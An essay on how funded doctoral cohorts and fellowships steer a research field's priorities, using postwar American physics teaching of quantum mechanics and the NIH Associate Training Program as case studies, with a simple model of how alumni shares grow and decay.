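# How Funded Doctoral Cohorts Shape a Research Field's Priorities

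## What a funded cohort is and how it could change a field

A funded cohort is a group of researchers, mostly doctoral students, whom one programme selects, pays and trains at about the same time. Governments and foundations fund cohorts partly to get more researchers and partly to get particular kinds of researchers, such as people who can work across two disciplines or who will take up a subject that universities have neglected. Funders with the second aim are trying to change what a field studies through people at the start of their careers.

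In the United States the practice grew after the Second World War, when, according to the Association of American Universities' *Graduate Education Funding*, the country chose to support much of its basic research through universities. The US National Science Foundation has awarded graduate fellowships to more than 70,000 people since 1952. The Whitaker Foundation, an American charity, later used training money to build up biomedical engineering, and British research councils fund doctoral centres in subjects they want to strengthen. Some of the newest programmes are short fellowships in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend.

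How far a programme can steer a field depends on who selects the students and who chooses their research questions. Who makes these choices varies with how the money reaches the student.

### Five ways of paying for research training

| Form | Where the money goes | Who chooses the student | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | To an individual student | The funder | The student, within the funder's list of fields |
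| Training grant (traineeship) | To a department or programme | The department or programme | Student and supervisor, within the programme's area |
| Research assistantship | To a supervisor's research grant, which pays the student | The supervisor | The supervisor, in the grant proposal |
| Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) | To a UK centre that admits yearly groups of PhD students | The centre and its supervisors | Mostly the supervisors, within a named research area |
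| Mentored short fellowship | To an individual, for a few months outside a degree | The programme and its mentors | Mostly the mentor |

The last column matters most for a field's priorities, and practice there is less clear-cut than the rules. The National Science Foundation (NSF) picks its own fellows, offers each a stipend of $37,000 a year for three years, and lets them move to another university after the first year. It says the aim is to give fellows freedom to pursue their own ideas. But it funds only the fields on its list, and gives extra weight to priority areas that follow the administration's budget. Zhang (2026), in *NSF Graduate Research Fellowships Expected to Fall Next Year*, reports that the agency has removed research on science education from the list for the 2027 awards. Two former programme officers told Zhang that the 2025 awards had heavily favoured quantum information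 science and AI.

Students may also not use the freedom their funding gives them. *Agentic Actions and Agentic Perspectives Among Fellowship-Funded Engineering Doctoral Students* (2025) reports interviews with 23 students at one American university. Several who began their doctorates with outside fellowships felt they had a wider choice of supervisor, and one designed his own dissertation project. Students whose multi-year awards arrived in the second year or later mostly carried on with what they were already doing. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but it is easy to explain, since by the second year a student has a supervisor and a half-built project. Another student had freedom early and resented it because her supervisors, who were not paying her, gave her little guidance.

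Under the institutional training grants of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the university's programme director selects the trainees and designs the curriculum, according to NIH. The funder still sets the broad subject. Programmes funded by the National Cancer Institute, for instance, "must be cancer focused", according to NIH's *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Institutional Research Training Grant* (2023). AAU notes that departments can use such grants to build programmes in new or emerging fields, which makes the grants well suited to a funder that wants to promote particular subjects.

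Research assistants seldom form a cohort, because each supervisor hires separately. They are the usual case, and so a baseline for judging the others. In 2023, research assistantships were the main support of 41.2% of US doctoral students in science and engineering, compared with 23.0% for teaching assistantships and 15.5% for fellowships, according to *Data-Driven by Design* (2026). A research assistant's topic usually follows from what the supervisor promised in a grant proposal. Donna Ginther of the University of Kansas said at a 2025 summit that the system rewards professors for winning grants and hiring people who can finish the work, according to the proceedings, the National Academies' *Reimagining STEMM Graduate Education and Postdoctoral Career Development* (2025).

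The British centres are the most fully specified. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council asked for at least 50 students in five yearly cohorts, a four-year doctorate, assessed coursework, 20 to 40 supervisors, and a link to at least one of the council's seven strategic priorities, according to *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body for the public research councils. Students in a centre often pick their project from a list. The SATURN CDT's *Research projects* page lists the projects that applicants to a nuclear centre can browse for years two to four, after a first year of training. At another centre, the supervisor of an advertised project selects the candidate, according to Materials 4.0 CDT's *Join us as a PhD student*. UKRI is now replacing its separate schemes with "focal" and "landscape" awards, described in its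 *Doctoral training investment framework*. Focal awards concentrate students on a theme and take over the role of the centres. Landscape awards cover broad areas, and in the arts and humanities they let students suggest their own topics, according to Times Higher Education's *AHRC names winners of new PhD funding awards* (2025).

A mentored short fellowship does all this in weeks. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a programme in Berkeley and London, ran for ten weeks in autumn 2026, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months. Its places are grouped into "streams", each built around the research agenda (the questions and methods) of one or more mentors. Applicants and streams rank each other, a process that MATS staff compare to applying to PhD supervisors in *Frequently asked questions*. After that, how much choice fellows have over their projects depends on the mentor.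 In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream write "We will assign the project direction", while a biosecurity mentor offers "wide latitude".

### From the cohort to the field

The simplest way for a programme to affect a field is to put more people in it. Ginther told the National Academies summit about a recent study that found federal funding and the number of new PhDs rising roughly in step. But a head count can mislead, because a fellowship may go to someone a supervisor would otherwise have hired. The fellowship then either frees grant money for another student or only changes who pays. Extra people spread evenly across a field also do not change its priorities.

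Selection can shift a field's priorities, because every admissions rule favours some kinds of people. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of the summer 2026 intake, describes one such rule. About 2,200 people applied and about 120 received offers. The programme scored applicants to empirical projects 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. It then multiplied the research score by 1.0 for experience directly relevant to the chosen streams, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience. This is a sensible way to find people who can be useful within ten weeks, but it puts newcomers from distant subjects, who might have brought different questions, at a disadvantage.

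Members of a cohort choose from the questions the programme offers. The choice may be as wide as a list of eligible fields or as narrow as a single project. Steering people at this stage may be cheap compared with steering them later. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used NIH data to estimate how established scientists respond to money reserved for particular topics, and found that even a small change of direction takes a great deal of it. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a post on a London School of Economics blog, puts the figure at roughly $4 million in expected funding for a 30% change in a scientist's work. NSF budgets $159,000 for a whole three-year fellowship, so $4 million would pay for about 25 fellows. The comparison is rough, because the $4 million also buys research and nobody has run Myers's calculation on students. Still, it suggests why a funder might prefer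 to reach people before they have a laboratory and a reputation to protect.

Training also passes on methods and habits, such as which instruments to use, what counts as a good result, and when to stop reading and start an experiment. Economists and sociologists call the lasting effect of this early training imprinting. *Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) attributes its strength to early careers being both brittle, in that a small setback can push a person out of research, and malleable, in that people change direction more easily when young. Fellowships give students the most freedom but may also shape them least. Unlike doctoral centres, they have no syllabus, and supervisors have less reason to closely train students with outside money than to train research assistants, whose work feeds into the supervisors' own. *Illuminating systematic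 differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients* cites a study by Blume-Kohout and Adhikari in which biomedical research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than fellows to take a research job.

Finally, some alumni become supervisors, reviewers and members of hiring committees, and what they learned in the cohort then influences students the programme never funded. This is slow and depends on where alumni end up working. A programme whose graduates mostly leave for companies may change an industry but have little effect on the university departments that train new researchers.

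### The amount of research and its direction

A programme can increase the amount of research in a field without changing the field's priorities. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 100 of them on safety. If a programme brings the total to 2,000 and the safety papers to 200, the field publishes twice as much, but safety's share is still 10%. If the total stays at 1,000 and the safety papers rise to 200, safety's share doubles to 20%, a change in priorities that can't be seen in the total number of papers.

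Most evaluations measure only the amount of research activity, such as degrees, papers, citations, grants and research jobs, which universities and funders already record. To measure direction, an evaluator has to sort papers by topic or method, which involves judgement, and then estimate where the field would have gone without the funding. The estimate is the hard part, because funders like subjects that are already growing. If NSF favours AI in its awards and the share of AI dissertations then goes up, the awards may have caused some of the rise, or it might have happened without them.

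### Selection effect and training effect

The same difficulty arises for individuals. When alumni of a programme differ from other researchers, the difference comes partly from who was admitted (the selection effect) and partly from what the programme did to them (the training effect).

An invented example shows how large the first part can be. A foundation wants more chemists to work on batteries and offers 20 fellowships. One hundred people apply. Forty are already set on batteries, and 75% of them will be working on batteries in ten years. The other 60 are undecided, and 25% of them will be working on batteries by then. The selection panel prefers applicants with a clear plan, so it tends to pick the committed ones. Assume the fellowship has no effect on anybody.

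| Group | Already set on batteries | Undecided | Working on batteries after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 fellows | 16 | 4 | 13 (65%) |
| 20 applicants who came closest | 14 | 6 | 12 (60%) |
| 60 other rejected applicants | 10 | 50 | 20 (33%) |

Suppose a fellowship has no effect on what its fellows study, and 65% of them work on batteries, compared with 10% of all chemistry PhDs. An evaluator who compares these two groups would wrongly credit the fellowship with a 55-point increase. Most chemistry PhDs never applied, and most never wanted to work on batteries. Comparing the fellows with all 80 rejected applicants, 40% of whom end up working on batteries, reduces the false effect to 25 points. Comparing them only with the 20 rejected applicants who came closest to being funded, which is called a near-miss comparison, reduces it to 5 points.

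If the fellowship raises an undecided fellow's chance of going into batteries from 25% to 75%, three of the four undecided fellows do so instead of one, and the total rises to 15 of the 20 fellows, or 75%. The gap between fellows and near-misses is then 15 percentage points. Training accounts for 10 of those points and selection for 5, but the evaluator can observe only the combined gap.

Settled interests of this kind are common among real students. *Modeling when and how physics PhD students search for a research group* (2024) describes students who had settled on a topic through undergraduate research and found a supervisor before they arrived. If such students win a place in a programme on their chosen topic and stay with it, the programme has funded their interest but did little to create it.

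Near-miss comparisons need records of rejected applicants, which many programmes throw away or keep private. Azoulay and colleagues had such records for an NIH training programme. NSF creates a convenient comparison group every year by giving an "Honorable Mention" to strong applicants who receive no award. The method works best where a panel ranks candidates by score and an evaluator can compare those just above and just below the cut-off, where the decision is close to luck.

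Comparing fellows with near misses, the applicants who narrowly failed to win funding, has weaknesses too. Panels usually have reasons for their choices, so some selection effect remains, as it did among the NIH applicants. Near misses also rarely go unfunded, and when they find another fellowship or an assistantship, the comparison measures one kind of support against another. Applying may itself be a form of training. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* suggests, but does not test, that writing a proposal under a mentor's supervision might be part of what makes NIH's postdoctoral fellowships effective. If so, rejected applicants have had some of the treatment and the comparison understates its effect. Near-miss studies also follow individuals, so if a programme draws a whole department towards a topic, fellows and near misses there move together and the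 gap between them stays at zero while the field changes.

### Why effects can last for decades

Even a strong training effect reaches a field only as fast as alumni fill it. A simple model shows the pace. Let a programme train a share f of everyone who enters a field. Let the field grow at rate g a year, and let people leave it at rate d. Entrants must replace the leavers and supply the growth, so each year they amount to a fraction g + d of the field. The alumni share s then changes at the rate

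ds/dt = (g + d)(f − s),

and if the field starts with no alumni, after t years

s = f(1 − e^(−(g+d)t)).

The alumni share rises towards f but never exceeds it. Suppose the programme trains half of all entrants (f = 0.5) and 4% of researchers leave each year (d = 0.04). In a field of constant size, alumni make up about 9% of researchers after 5 years and 28% after 20. If the field grows at 25% a year, they make up about 38% after 5 years, because most of its researchers are new by then.

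By the same arithmetic, the alumni share shrinks at the rate g + d after the programme closes. In the field of constant size it halves about every 17 years, so if a programme ran for 20 years and its alumni reached 28% of the field, they would still make up about 12% two decades after the last intake. In the fast-growing field the share halves in under two and a half years. A young field therefore takes on a programme's character quickly, but also dilutes it quickly if the money stops while growth continues.

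The model assumes that f, g and d stay fixed, that alumni leave at the same rate as everyone else, and that they keep the interests they were trained in. The assumption about leaving is probably too cautious for good programmes, since Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH alumni were less likely than unsuccessful applicants to abandon research. If alumni left at 2% a year and others at 4%, the alumni share in the constant field would be 30% after 20 years, only slightly above the basic figure, but would approach 67% in the long run instead of 50%.

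Assuming that alumni's interests stay constant is a much bigger assumption. If 10% of the alumni still working on the programme's questions dropped them each year, only about 13% of a field of constant size would be pursuing those questions after 20 years, less than half of what the basic model gives. Whether a programme has a lasting effect on a field's direction therefore depends largely on how well imprinting holds, which can't be determined by counting the alumni still in research.

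An alumni share also doesn't measure influence directly. In the battery example, the fellowship changed the path of 10 in every 100 fellows. If such fellows came to make up 28% of chemists, the programme would have redirected fewer than 3 in every 100 chemists. But the share can also understate influence, because the model ignores rank. In a field that has grown quickly, the early alumni may be a small minority, but they have the longest experience and supervise many of the newcomers.

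## American physics students after 1945 and the teaching of quantum mechanics

After the Second World War, American universities trained more physicists than ever before. Several government bodies paid for the students by different routes and nobody selected them as a group, so they were not a funded cohort in the strict sense. The sponsors mostly wanted more physicists. The case therefore shows whether adding people, with no plan to steer them, can change what a field's researchers work on. In *Quantum Legacies* (2020), the historian of physics David Kaiser argues that it can, because professors taught quantum mechanics differently to forty or a hundred students than to a dozen.

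### The boom, the bust and the money

Between 1890 and 1941, the annual number of physics PhDs in the United States doubled about every thirteen years. From 1945 to 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, according to Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012), and no other field grew as fast. The postwar rate exaggerates the change because 1945 was a wartime low, after students had left for the armed forces and the weapons projects. Universities awarded about 150 physics PhDs a year just before the war and about 500 in 1951, so the number doubled roughly every six years over that whole period, still twice the old pace. Output levelled off in the 1950s, rose steeply again after 1957 and peaked in 1971. The number of universities awarding the degree rose from 52 in 1950 to 148 in 1970.

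Defence agencies supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to Forman's *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987). His count includes the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian agency that ran the nuclear weapons complex. The share rose even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950 to support research from a civilian budget. Students received this money chiefly through their supervisors' research contracts. The GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education, also helped bring more than two million of them into colleges and universities. Fellowships played a small part before 1958. The NSF's *Sixth Annual Report* (1956) lists 172 awards to doctoral students in physics and astronomy for 1956–57, when Berkeley's physics department alone had more than 200 graduate students.

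Officials talked about these students as war material. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that the country should stockpile and ration its "scientific manpower". Kaiser (2020), in *Cold War Classroom*, a set of lecture slides, describes a 1951 commission memo in which the number of particle accelerators to build was the number of nuclear physicists eager to use them divided by five, the size of an effective team. In 1953, 75% of the physicists who had completed PhDs with the commission's support took jobs with it.

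As the number of students grew, they became more alike. Women's share of physics PhDs fell from about 4% in the 1930s to about 2% in the 1950s, and their share of bachelor's degrees in physics fell from 16% to 4%. In a lecture that accompanies the slides, Kaiser (2020) adds that racial bias in how the GI Bill was run limited who could benefit from it. A programme that aims only to increase student numbers still selects people through universities' existing customs.

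The boom ended because physics lost several kinds of support at about the same time. Auditors at the Department of Defense questioned whether basic research on campuses had been worth the money, and students protested against the military's presence there. The government stopped excusing undergraduates from the Vietnam draft in 1967 and graduate students two years later, and then cut spending on defence and education. The number of physics PhDs awarded each year fell 47% from its 1971 peak by 1980, while the total for all fields fell 8%. Job openings fell even faster. In 1963, employers registered 514 openings with the American Institute of Physics' placement service, and 449 students were looking for work. In 1971, employers registered 53 openings, and 1,053 students applied.

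### The miscounted Soviet graduates and the 1958 Act

The second climb in PhD numbers was partly due to a statistical mistake. Two Soviet émigrés published studies of technical education in the Soviet Union, Nicholas DeWitt at Harvard in 1955 and Alexander Korol at MIT in 1957. The CIA secretly funded both men's research centres. DeWitt's tables seemed to show that Soviet universities were producing two to three times as many graduates a year in engineering and applied science as American ones.

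DeWitt warned at length against reading the tables this way. Many of the Soviet graduates were correspondence students, who mailed their homework to overworked instructors and did no laboratory work. The totals also included degrees in agriculture and health but left out mathematics and the natural sciences. When Kaiser recalculated DeWitt's figures with the sciences and without agriculture and health, the Soviet lead fell by a factor of ten. In physics, the subject that worried people most, the United States was graduating twice as many students as the Soviet Union.

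Newspapers and officials repeated the ratio without the warnings. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, physicists repeated the ratio too. Isidor Rabi urged President Eisenhower to use the launch as a reason to train more scientists. Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, quoted the ratio in radio talks, and his handwritten notes show that he did not know where it came from. Kaiser compares the episode to a stock market bubble, in which excitement raises prices and higher prices create more excitement.

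Congress passed the National Defense Education Act in September 1958, at a cost of about $1 billion. In its first four years the Act paid for 7,000 new graduate fellowships, or 1,750 a year. Kaiser compares this with the 2,500 PhDs that American universities had been awarding annually in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, and concludes that the country's capacity to fund such students had grown by 70% overnight. This is probably too high, because the Act also covered area studies, such as the languages and politics of the Soviet bloc, and the 2,500 figure includes only students who finished. In the lecture Kaiser also says there had been practically no federal fellowships before, but NSF alone awarded 775 to doctoral students for 1956–57.

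The National Defense Education Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 85-864*, 1958) aimed to secure "trained manpower of sufficient quality and quantity", but forbade federal officials to direct or supervise any curriculum or programme of instruction. Evaluators have accordingly looked at the people trained and their numbers. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) followed the fellows' careers. IDA's *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* concentrates on the teaching workforce and concludes that four parts of the Act, including the fellowships, contributed to general upward trends. Neither study's results show whether the extra students changed physics.

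### Quantum mechanics in small classes and large ones

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and the particles inside them, is a good place to look for such a change because physicists can teach it in two different ways. They can teach it as a method of calculation, in which students solve the Schrödinger equation to get a wave function and use it to work out the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Or they can dwell on what the theory implies. Because it gives only probabilities, it raises the question of whether events at this scale have causes in the ordinary sense. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a particle's position and momentum cannot both have exact values at once, and physicists disagree about what happens at the moment of measurement, when a spread of probabilities gives way to one result.

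Before the war, American physicists taught both calculation and questions of interpretation in quantum mechanics. J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the subject at Berkeley to about two dozen students at a time. Nearly a fifth of his lecture notes dealt with interpretation, which he covered before the first practical calculations. Textbooks opened with warnings about philosophical difficulties. Starting in 1929, Caltech students recorded the questions from their oral exams in shared notebooks. Entries from the 1930s include questions about the physical meaning of the wave function and the nature of observation.

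Within a few years of the war's end, the exam questions had changed. In 1953 a Caltech student complained in the student notebooks that the work he had put into "paradoxes and queer logical points" had been useless. Other students advised their successors to memorise the standard calculations. By the mid-1950s Stanford, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Columbia and MIT had all replaced the essay questions in their written exams with calculations.

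Kaiser's explanation is class size. His main evidence is a comparison of graduate courses from the 1950s, when most departments had grown much larger but a few had not. He collected lecture notes, estimated each course's enrolment, and measured how much of the material dealt with interpretation. The courses he calls philosophical had about 13 students and devoted 12.8% of their material to interpretation, compared with about 39 students and 2.6% in the courses he calls pragmatic.

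The lecture notes show the contrast. Lothar Nordheim, who taught a dozen students at Duke in 1950, asked in his first lecture how quantum mechanics affected causality, then spent two more lectures on the double-slit experiment, in which single particles behave like waves. At Chicago, Enrico Fermi spent twice as long on the properties of one family of mathematical functions as on the uncertainty principle. Freeman Dyson told his class at Cornell, nearly three times the size of Nordheim's, that he would not follow the textbook closely because it contained "too much philosophy".

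The comparison rests on very few courses. The book's notes identify nine sets of lectures by eight physicists, and the slides name only three men who kept to the older style: Nordheim, Saul Epstein at Nebraska and Edward Hill at Minnesota. Kaiser estimated most class sizes from the number of PhDs that each department awarded four or five years later, though the estimates matched enrolment in the four cases where he found records. The slides also group the courses by teaching style, which partly accounts for the gap in content between the groups, but Kaiser found that the philosophical courses were also smaller.

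Even that may reflect who the lecturers were rather than how many students they had. The large classes he describes were at Chicago, Cornell and Caltech, where the lecturers were among the most productive theorists in the world. Fermi, Bethe, Dyson and Richard Feynman might have taught calculation to ten students as readily as to forty. Feynman told his graduate class that questions of interpretation were "not necessary for the further development of physics", which sounds like a conviction rather than a response to class size. However, Caltech was already a leading department in the 1930s, when its examiners were asking about the nature of observation.

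Kaiser considers three other explanations and rejects them. Physicists had not solved the puzzles, since people outside the United States were still working on them. Employers do not seem to have driven the change, because he found no correlation between how a department taught quantum mechanics and where its students went to work. Historians including Peter Galison have put forward the third explanation, that wartime work turned physicists into pragmatists. In *Physics Between War and Peace*, Galison describes how the war altered every part of science funding. A physicist who had spent years producing numbers against a deadline might well have lost patience with philosophy. Nordheim, however, had directed the physics division at the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, and he left Duke to work on the hydrogen bomb soon after giving the course described above. His case shows that war work did not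 make every physicist a pragmatist, though it may have had that effect on most.

### Textbooks and thesis topics

Two textbooks from Oppenheimer's circle took different approaches to quantum mechanics. Leonard Schiff, Oppenheimer's former postdoctoral researcher, published *Quantum Mechanics* in 1949. It introduces the Schrödinger equation on page 21, and reviewers admired its homework problems. David Bohm, Oppenheimer's former doctoral student, published *Quantum Theory* in 1951 after trying out the material on classes of about twenty at Princeton. He reached the Schrödinger equation on page 191, after several chapters on concepts. Reviewers praised this book as well, and one who compared the two found Bohm's explanations clearer.

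Schiff's book became the standard text, with new editions in 1955 and 1968. A Berkeley professor who reviewed it for the publisher said it gave students a working knowledge of the subject. Bohm's book had no second edition and was not reprinted until 1989. Kaiser attributes the difference to rising student numbers, since a book full of well-judged problems suits a professor with a large class to grade. But Bohm also lost his job at Princeton a few months after the book came out, because he had refused to name names to the congressional committee investigating communists. He went to Brazil and forfeited his American passport. Schiff, meanwhile, became head of Stanford's department and edited the series in which his own book appeared. An exiled author is in a bad position to promote a textbook or revise it for American courses, so comparing the two books is, on its own, weak evidence about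 the effect of class size.

Between 1949 and 1979 American physicists published 33 quantum mechanics textbooks for first-year graduate students. With several assistants, Kaiser copied out all 6,261 homework problems from these books, including many that appear in more than one, and sorted them by whether they required a calculation or an answer in words. During the boom only about one in ten required an answer in words. Reviewers came to praise authors for leaving philosophy out. Problems in the later editions of Schiff's book would have defeated leading physicists of the 1930s, so the change did not make the subject easier.

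The best evidence linking changes in teaching to changes in research comes from Berkeley's personnel files. In the early 1950s the physics department let a young theorist go after a year and a half. The chairman had no complaint about his teaching or output, but objected that he worked on abstruse points in quantum field theory, the extension of quantum mechanics to fields such as light. In letters that Kaiser found, the chairman wrote that this work might prove important but that students could not easily get dissertations out of it. Junior professors needed subjects that students could break into projects that were neither trivial nor too slow. The department had recently rushed through another man's promotion largely because he was good at devising such projects.

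This evidence comes from one department, the largest in the country, where the pressure would have been greatest. But the mechanism is plausible wherever a professor has to find topics for many students. Research that divides into three-year projects becomes more valuable to the department, whatever its scientific merit, and someone whose work does not becomes a burden. Kaiser suggests that something similar may have happened in history departments. Social history, which offered a practically unlimited supply of new subjects, grew from 6.8% of American history dissertations in 1958 to 27.1% in 1978, and the students who finished in 1978 had entered when enrolment was at its peak. He offers this as a question for other historians, since the political movements of the period also drew people to social history.

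Any new style of physics would have spread through the profession quickly, because most physicists had joined it recently. The number of American scientists and engineers with PhDs rose from 45,000 in 1950 to 106,000 in 1963. Immigration aside, at least 58% of those working in 1963 had therefore earned the degree since 1950, and the number of physicists was growing faster than the number of chemists or mathematicians.

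### What came back after 1970

When student numbers fell, some of the old teaching returned. Stanford's records show both halves of the cycle.

| Period | New physics graduate students a year | Examinations at Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1950s | 10 to 12 | Faculty kept detailed notes on each student's oral exam; written exams included essays |
| Late 1950s to 1969 | About 30, rising to 37 | Individual notes stopped; written exams moved from essays to calculations |
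| 1970 to 1972 | 18, then 16 | Essay or short-answer questions made up 40% of the September 1972 exam |

Discussion questions made up 40% of the total, nearly double their share in the previous decade's exams, so they had become scarcer at Stanford in the 1960s but had not disappeared. In the same year the department started an informal seminar on "speculations in physics". New textbooks also changed. Robert Eisberg and Robert Resnick ended each chapter of their long 1974 textbook with a list of discussion questions. By then, first-year graduate enrolment in physics had dropped more than 60% from its peak. In a 1976 textbook by three physicists at Rice University, more than half the problems required qualitative answers.

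The speed of this reversal counts against the idea that war work had permanently changed physicists' outlook, and against a strong version of imprinting. Many of the professors who brought back essay questions had learned or taught physics when courses emphasized calculation, and they changed their teaching within about two years of the fall in student numbers. But other changes in the early 1970s, including the campus revolts and the withdrawal of military money, could also have made physicists more willing to speculate. Class size fell at the same time as everything that had supported it, so the bust is weaker evidence for any single cause than the comparison between classrooms.

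### Specialisation and the splitting of the *Physical Review*

Growth also divided physics into narrower specialities, and the division lasted. In 1928 Berkeley expected its doctoral students to have "a good general knowledge of the entire field of physics". Few departments asked for this after the war. Kaiser traces this change through the publications physicists used to keep up with one another.

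*Physics Abstracts* printed summaries of articles from journals around the world. It carried 4,090 abstracts in 1948, more than 10,000 in 1954 and more than 84,000 in 1971. In 1930 its index had eight main headings, only one of which was subdivided. By 1955 nuclear physics had its own heading with six subdivisions, and ten years later it had 35. In the late 1960s the publishers started a fortnightly newsletter that gave only authors and titles, because physicists could no longer get through the abstracts.

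The *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, printed fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. Its editor, Samuel Goudsmit, plotted the growth in articles beside the growth in membership of the American Physical Society, which rose with each year's new PhDs. In 1955 he asked members whether to divide the journal by subject, and most who replied were in favour. The society's council refused because influential members objected on principle to dividing physics into compartments. Goudsmit split the journal into two sections in 1963 anyway, since the printer could not bind an issue of more than 500 pages. When members could choose between the sections two years later, only 45% continued to take both. In 1970 the *Physical Review* became four separate journals.

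Submissions stopped growing in the same year and stayed flat for the rest of the decade. The editors had divided the journal to handle growth that had already ended, but they did not reunite it, and in the 1970s many subscribers chose to take only half of one of the new journals. A divided journal is harder to change than an exam, which a professor can rewrite in an afternoon, because each part acquires its own editors, readers and subscription lists, and physicists come to think of its subject as a field.

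It is hard to say how much of this specialisation was due to students. A literature that grows for any reason needs more headings, and European publishers split their physics journals at about the same time. But half the entries in *Physics Abstracts* in the 1950s and 1960s came from journals in the United States and the Soviet Union, the two countries where the number of physicists was growing fastest. Unlike the loss of conceptual questions, specialisation favours no particular subject. It changes who reads whom, and only indirectly what they study. Kaiser himself says that such correlations do not guarantee a cause but are a reason to look more closely in the archives.

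### Class size and defence money

The fellowships of the 1958 Act came too late to have started the change, because the Caltech complaint dates from 1953 and the essay questions had disappeared from the written exams by the mid-1950s. The fellowships probably prolonged the change by keeping classes full through the 1960s. The high enrolments of the early 1950s came from veterans' benefits and, above all, defence research money.

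Defence money may instead have changed physics directly, by paying for some kinds of work and neglecting others, with large classes as a side effect. Other countries offer a partial test. British and Soviet textbooks contained few discussion problems until enrolments there fell, as in the United States. In France, West Germany and Austria, which had no comparable surge of students, authors went on writing long chapters on interpretation, which American reviewers called excessive. But Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were also nuclear powers with large military research programmes, so they fit both explanations. Canada and France are more useful for separating the two. Canada had a surge of physics students and no bomb of its own, and Kaiser reports that its textbooks resembled the American ones. France was developing a bomb in the 1950s without a surge, and its textbooks stayed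 philosophical. Both cases favour class size, but only weakly, because Canadian professors had easy access to American books and French physicists may already have had a stronger taste for philosophy.

Forman made the case for direct influence, arguing that physicists who took military money "pretended a fundamental character to their work that it scarcely had", while the work served their sponsors as a tool. His main subject was quantum electronics, the field that produced the laser. Physicists at the time openly acknowledged the connection. In *Physics, physicists, and security*, published in *Physics Today*, Phelps and Pollard (1956) wrote that for fifteen years much of the country's physical research, and a high proportion of its physicists' working hours, had been related to national security.

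The historian Joan Bromberg tested the charge in the field Forman had studied. For *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006), she went through the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and the neighbouring field of quantum optics, and found that those who worked on military devices also worked on fundamental questions, including the foundations of quantum mechanics. Her main example is Marlan Scully, whose work on devices and work on fundamental questions contributed to each other. Scully studied laser physics with Willis Lamb at Yale and worked with Air Force weapons laboratories on uses of the laser, according to AIP's oral history *Marlan Scully*.

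Bromberg's evidence refutes the claim that military work crowded out an individual physicist's fundamental work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that military money shifted the balance of the whole field, because one distinguished physicist can do both military and fundamental work while most of his colleagues do only one. Scully also took his doctorate in the 1960s, and Forman's study ends in 1960, so Scully belongs to a later generation than the physicists Forman criticized.

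Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, takes a third position. He agrees that defence agencies were the main patrons of American civilian science from 1945 to 1957, but describes physics as flourishing and diversifying under them, in high-energy particle physics as well as in fields with direct military uses. This could be consistent with Forman's view if the amount of fundamental physics grew while its share of the work fell. Funding for basic physics research grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from just before the war. If fundamental questions had fallen from, say, 80% of the work to 40%, physicists would still have been doing more than twelve times as much work on them as before.

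Kaiser calls Forman's account "dollar determinism" because it doesn't explain how budgets change people's ideas. His own account offers one possible explanation. Defence agencies paid for students, the students filled the lecture halls, and professors dropped questions that were hard to teach and grade in large classes. The philosophy of quantum mechanics disappeared from exams without any general or programme officer having to disapprove of it.

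## Young doctors trained at the US National Institutes of Health, 1965 to 1975

Kaiser worked mainly from lecture notes, exams and textbooks, which show how physicists taught but not whether the teaching had a lasting effect on individual students. Azoulay and colleagues looked for such an effect, known as imprinting, by following applicants to NIH's Associate Training Program for decades. The programme brought newly qualified doctors to the agency's campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under NIH scientists.

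The associates already held medical degrees, usually arrived after an internship and a year of hospital training, and earned no further degree at NIH, so this was not a doctoral programme. But they resembled doctoral students in the respect that matters for imprinting, because few had done much research. About 60% of the applicants had published nothing. NIH selected, paid and trained the associates in yearly groups, so they were a funded cohort in the full sense, unlike the postwar physicists.

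The programme is still the best available test of imprinting. Conscription pushed many doctors with no plans for a research career into applying. Records survive for the applicants whom NIH interviewed but did not accept. The men's careers are nearly over, so almost all their output can be studied. Azoulay and colleagues also classified the men's papers by type as well as counting them.

### Research in place of military service

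In 1950, soon after the Korean War began, Congress changed the conscription law so that the armed forces could draft doctors, who had often avoided service because of their long training. The Berry Plan later let them postpone service through medical school and part of their hospital training. During the Vietnam War, the armed forces took about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. About 700 doctors, dentists and other health workers could serve in the US Public Health Service instead. NIH associates joined the Public Health Service as commissioned officers, so two years in a Bethesda laboratory met their military obligation.

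According to Klein's *The Legacy of the “Yellow Berets”* (1998), the programme grew from about 15 doctors in 1953 to 229 in 1973. “Yellow Berets” was a mocking nickname for the associates, a play on the army's Green Berets. In 1963, before the Vietnam War escalated, about a fifth of the men graduating from medical school applied, 1,464 in all, and NIH took 53. By 1971 the proportion applying may have been close to 80%, though this figure comes from recollections that nobody can check. Demand collapsed when the draft ended in 1973. NIH could not fill its places the next year, and by 1976 it had only 108 associates.

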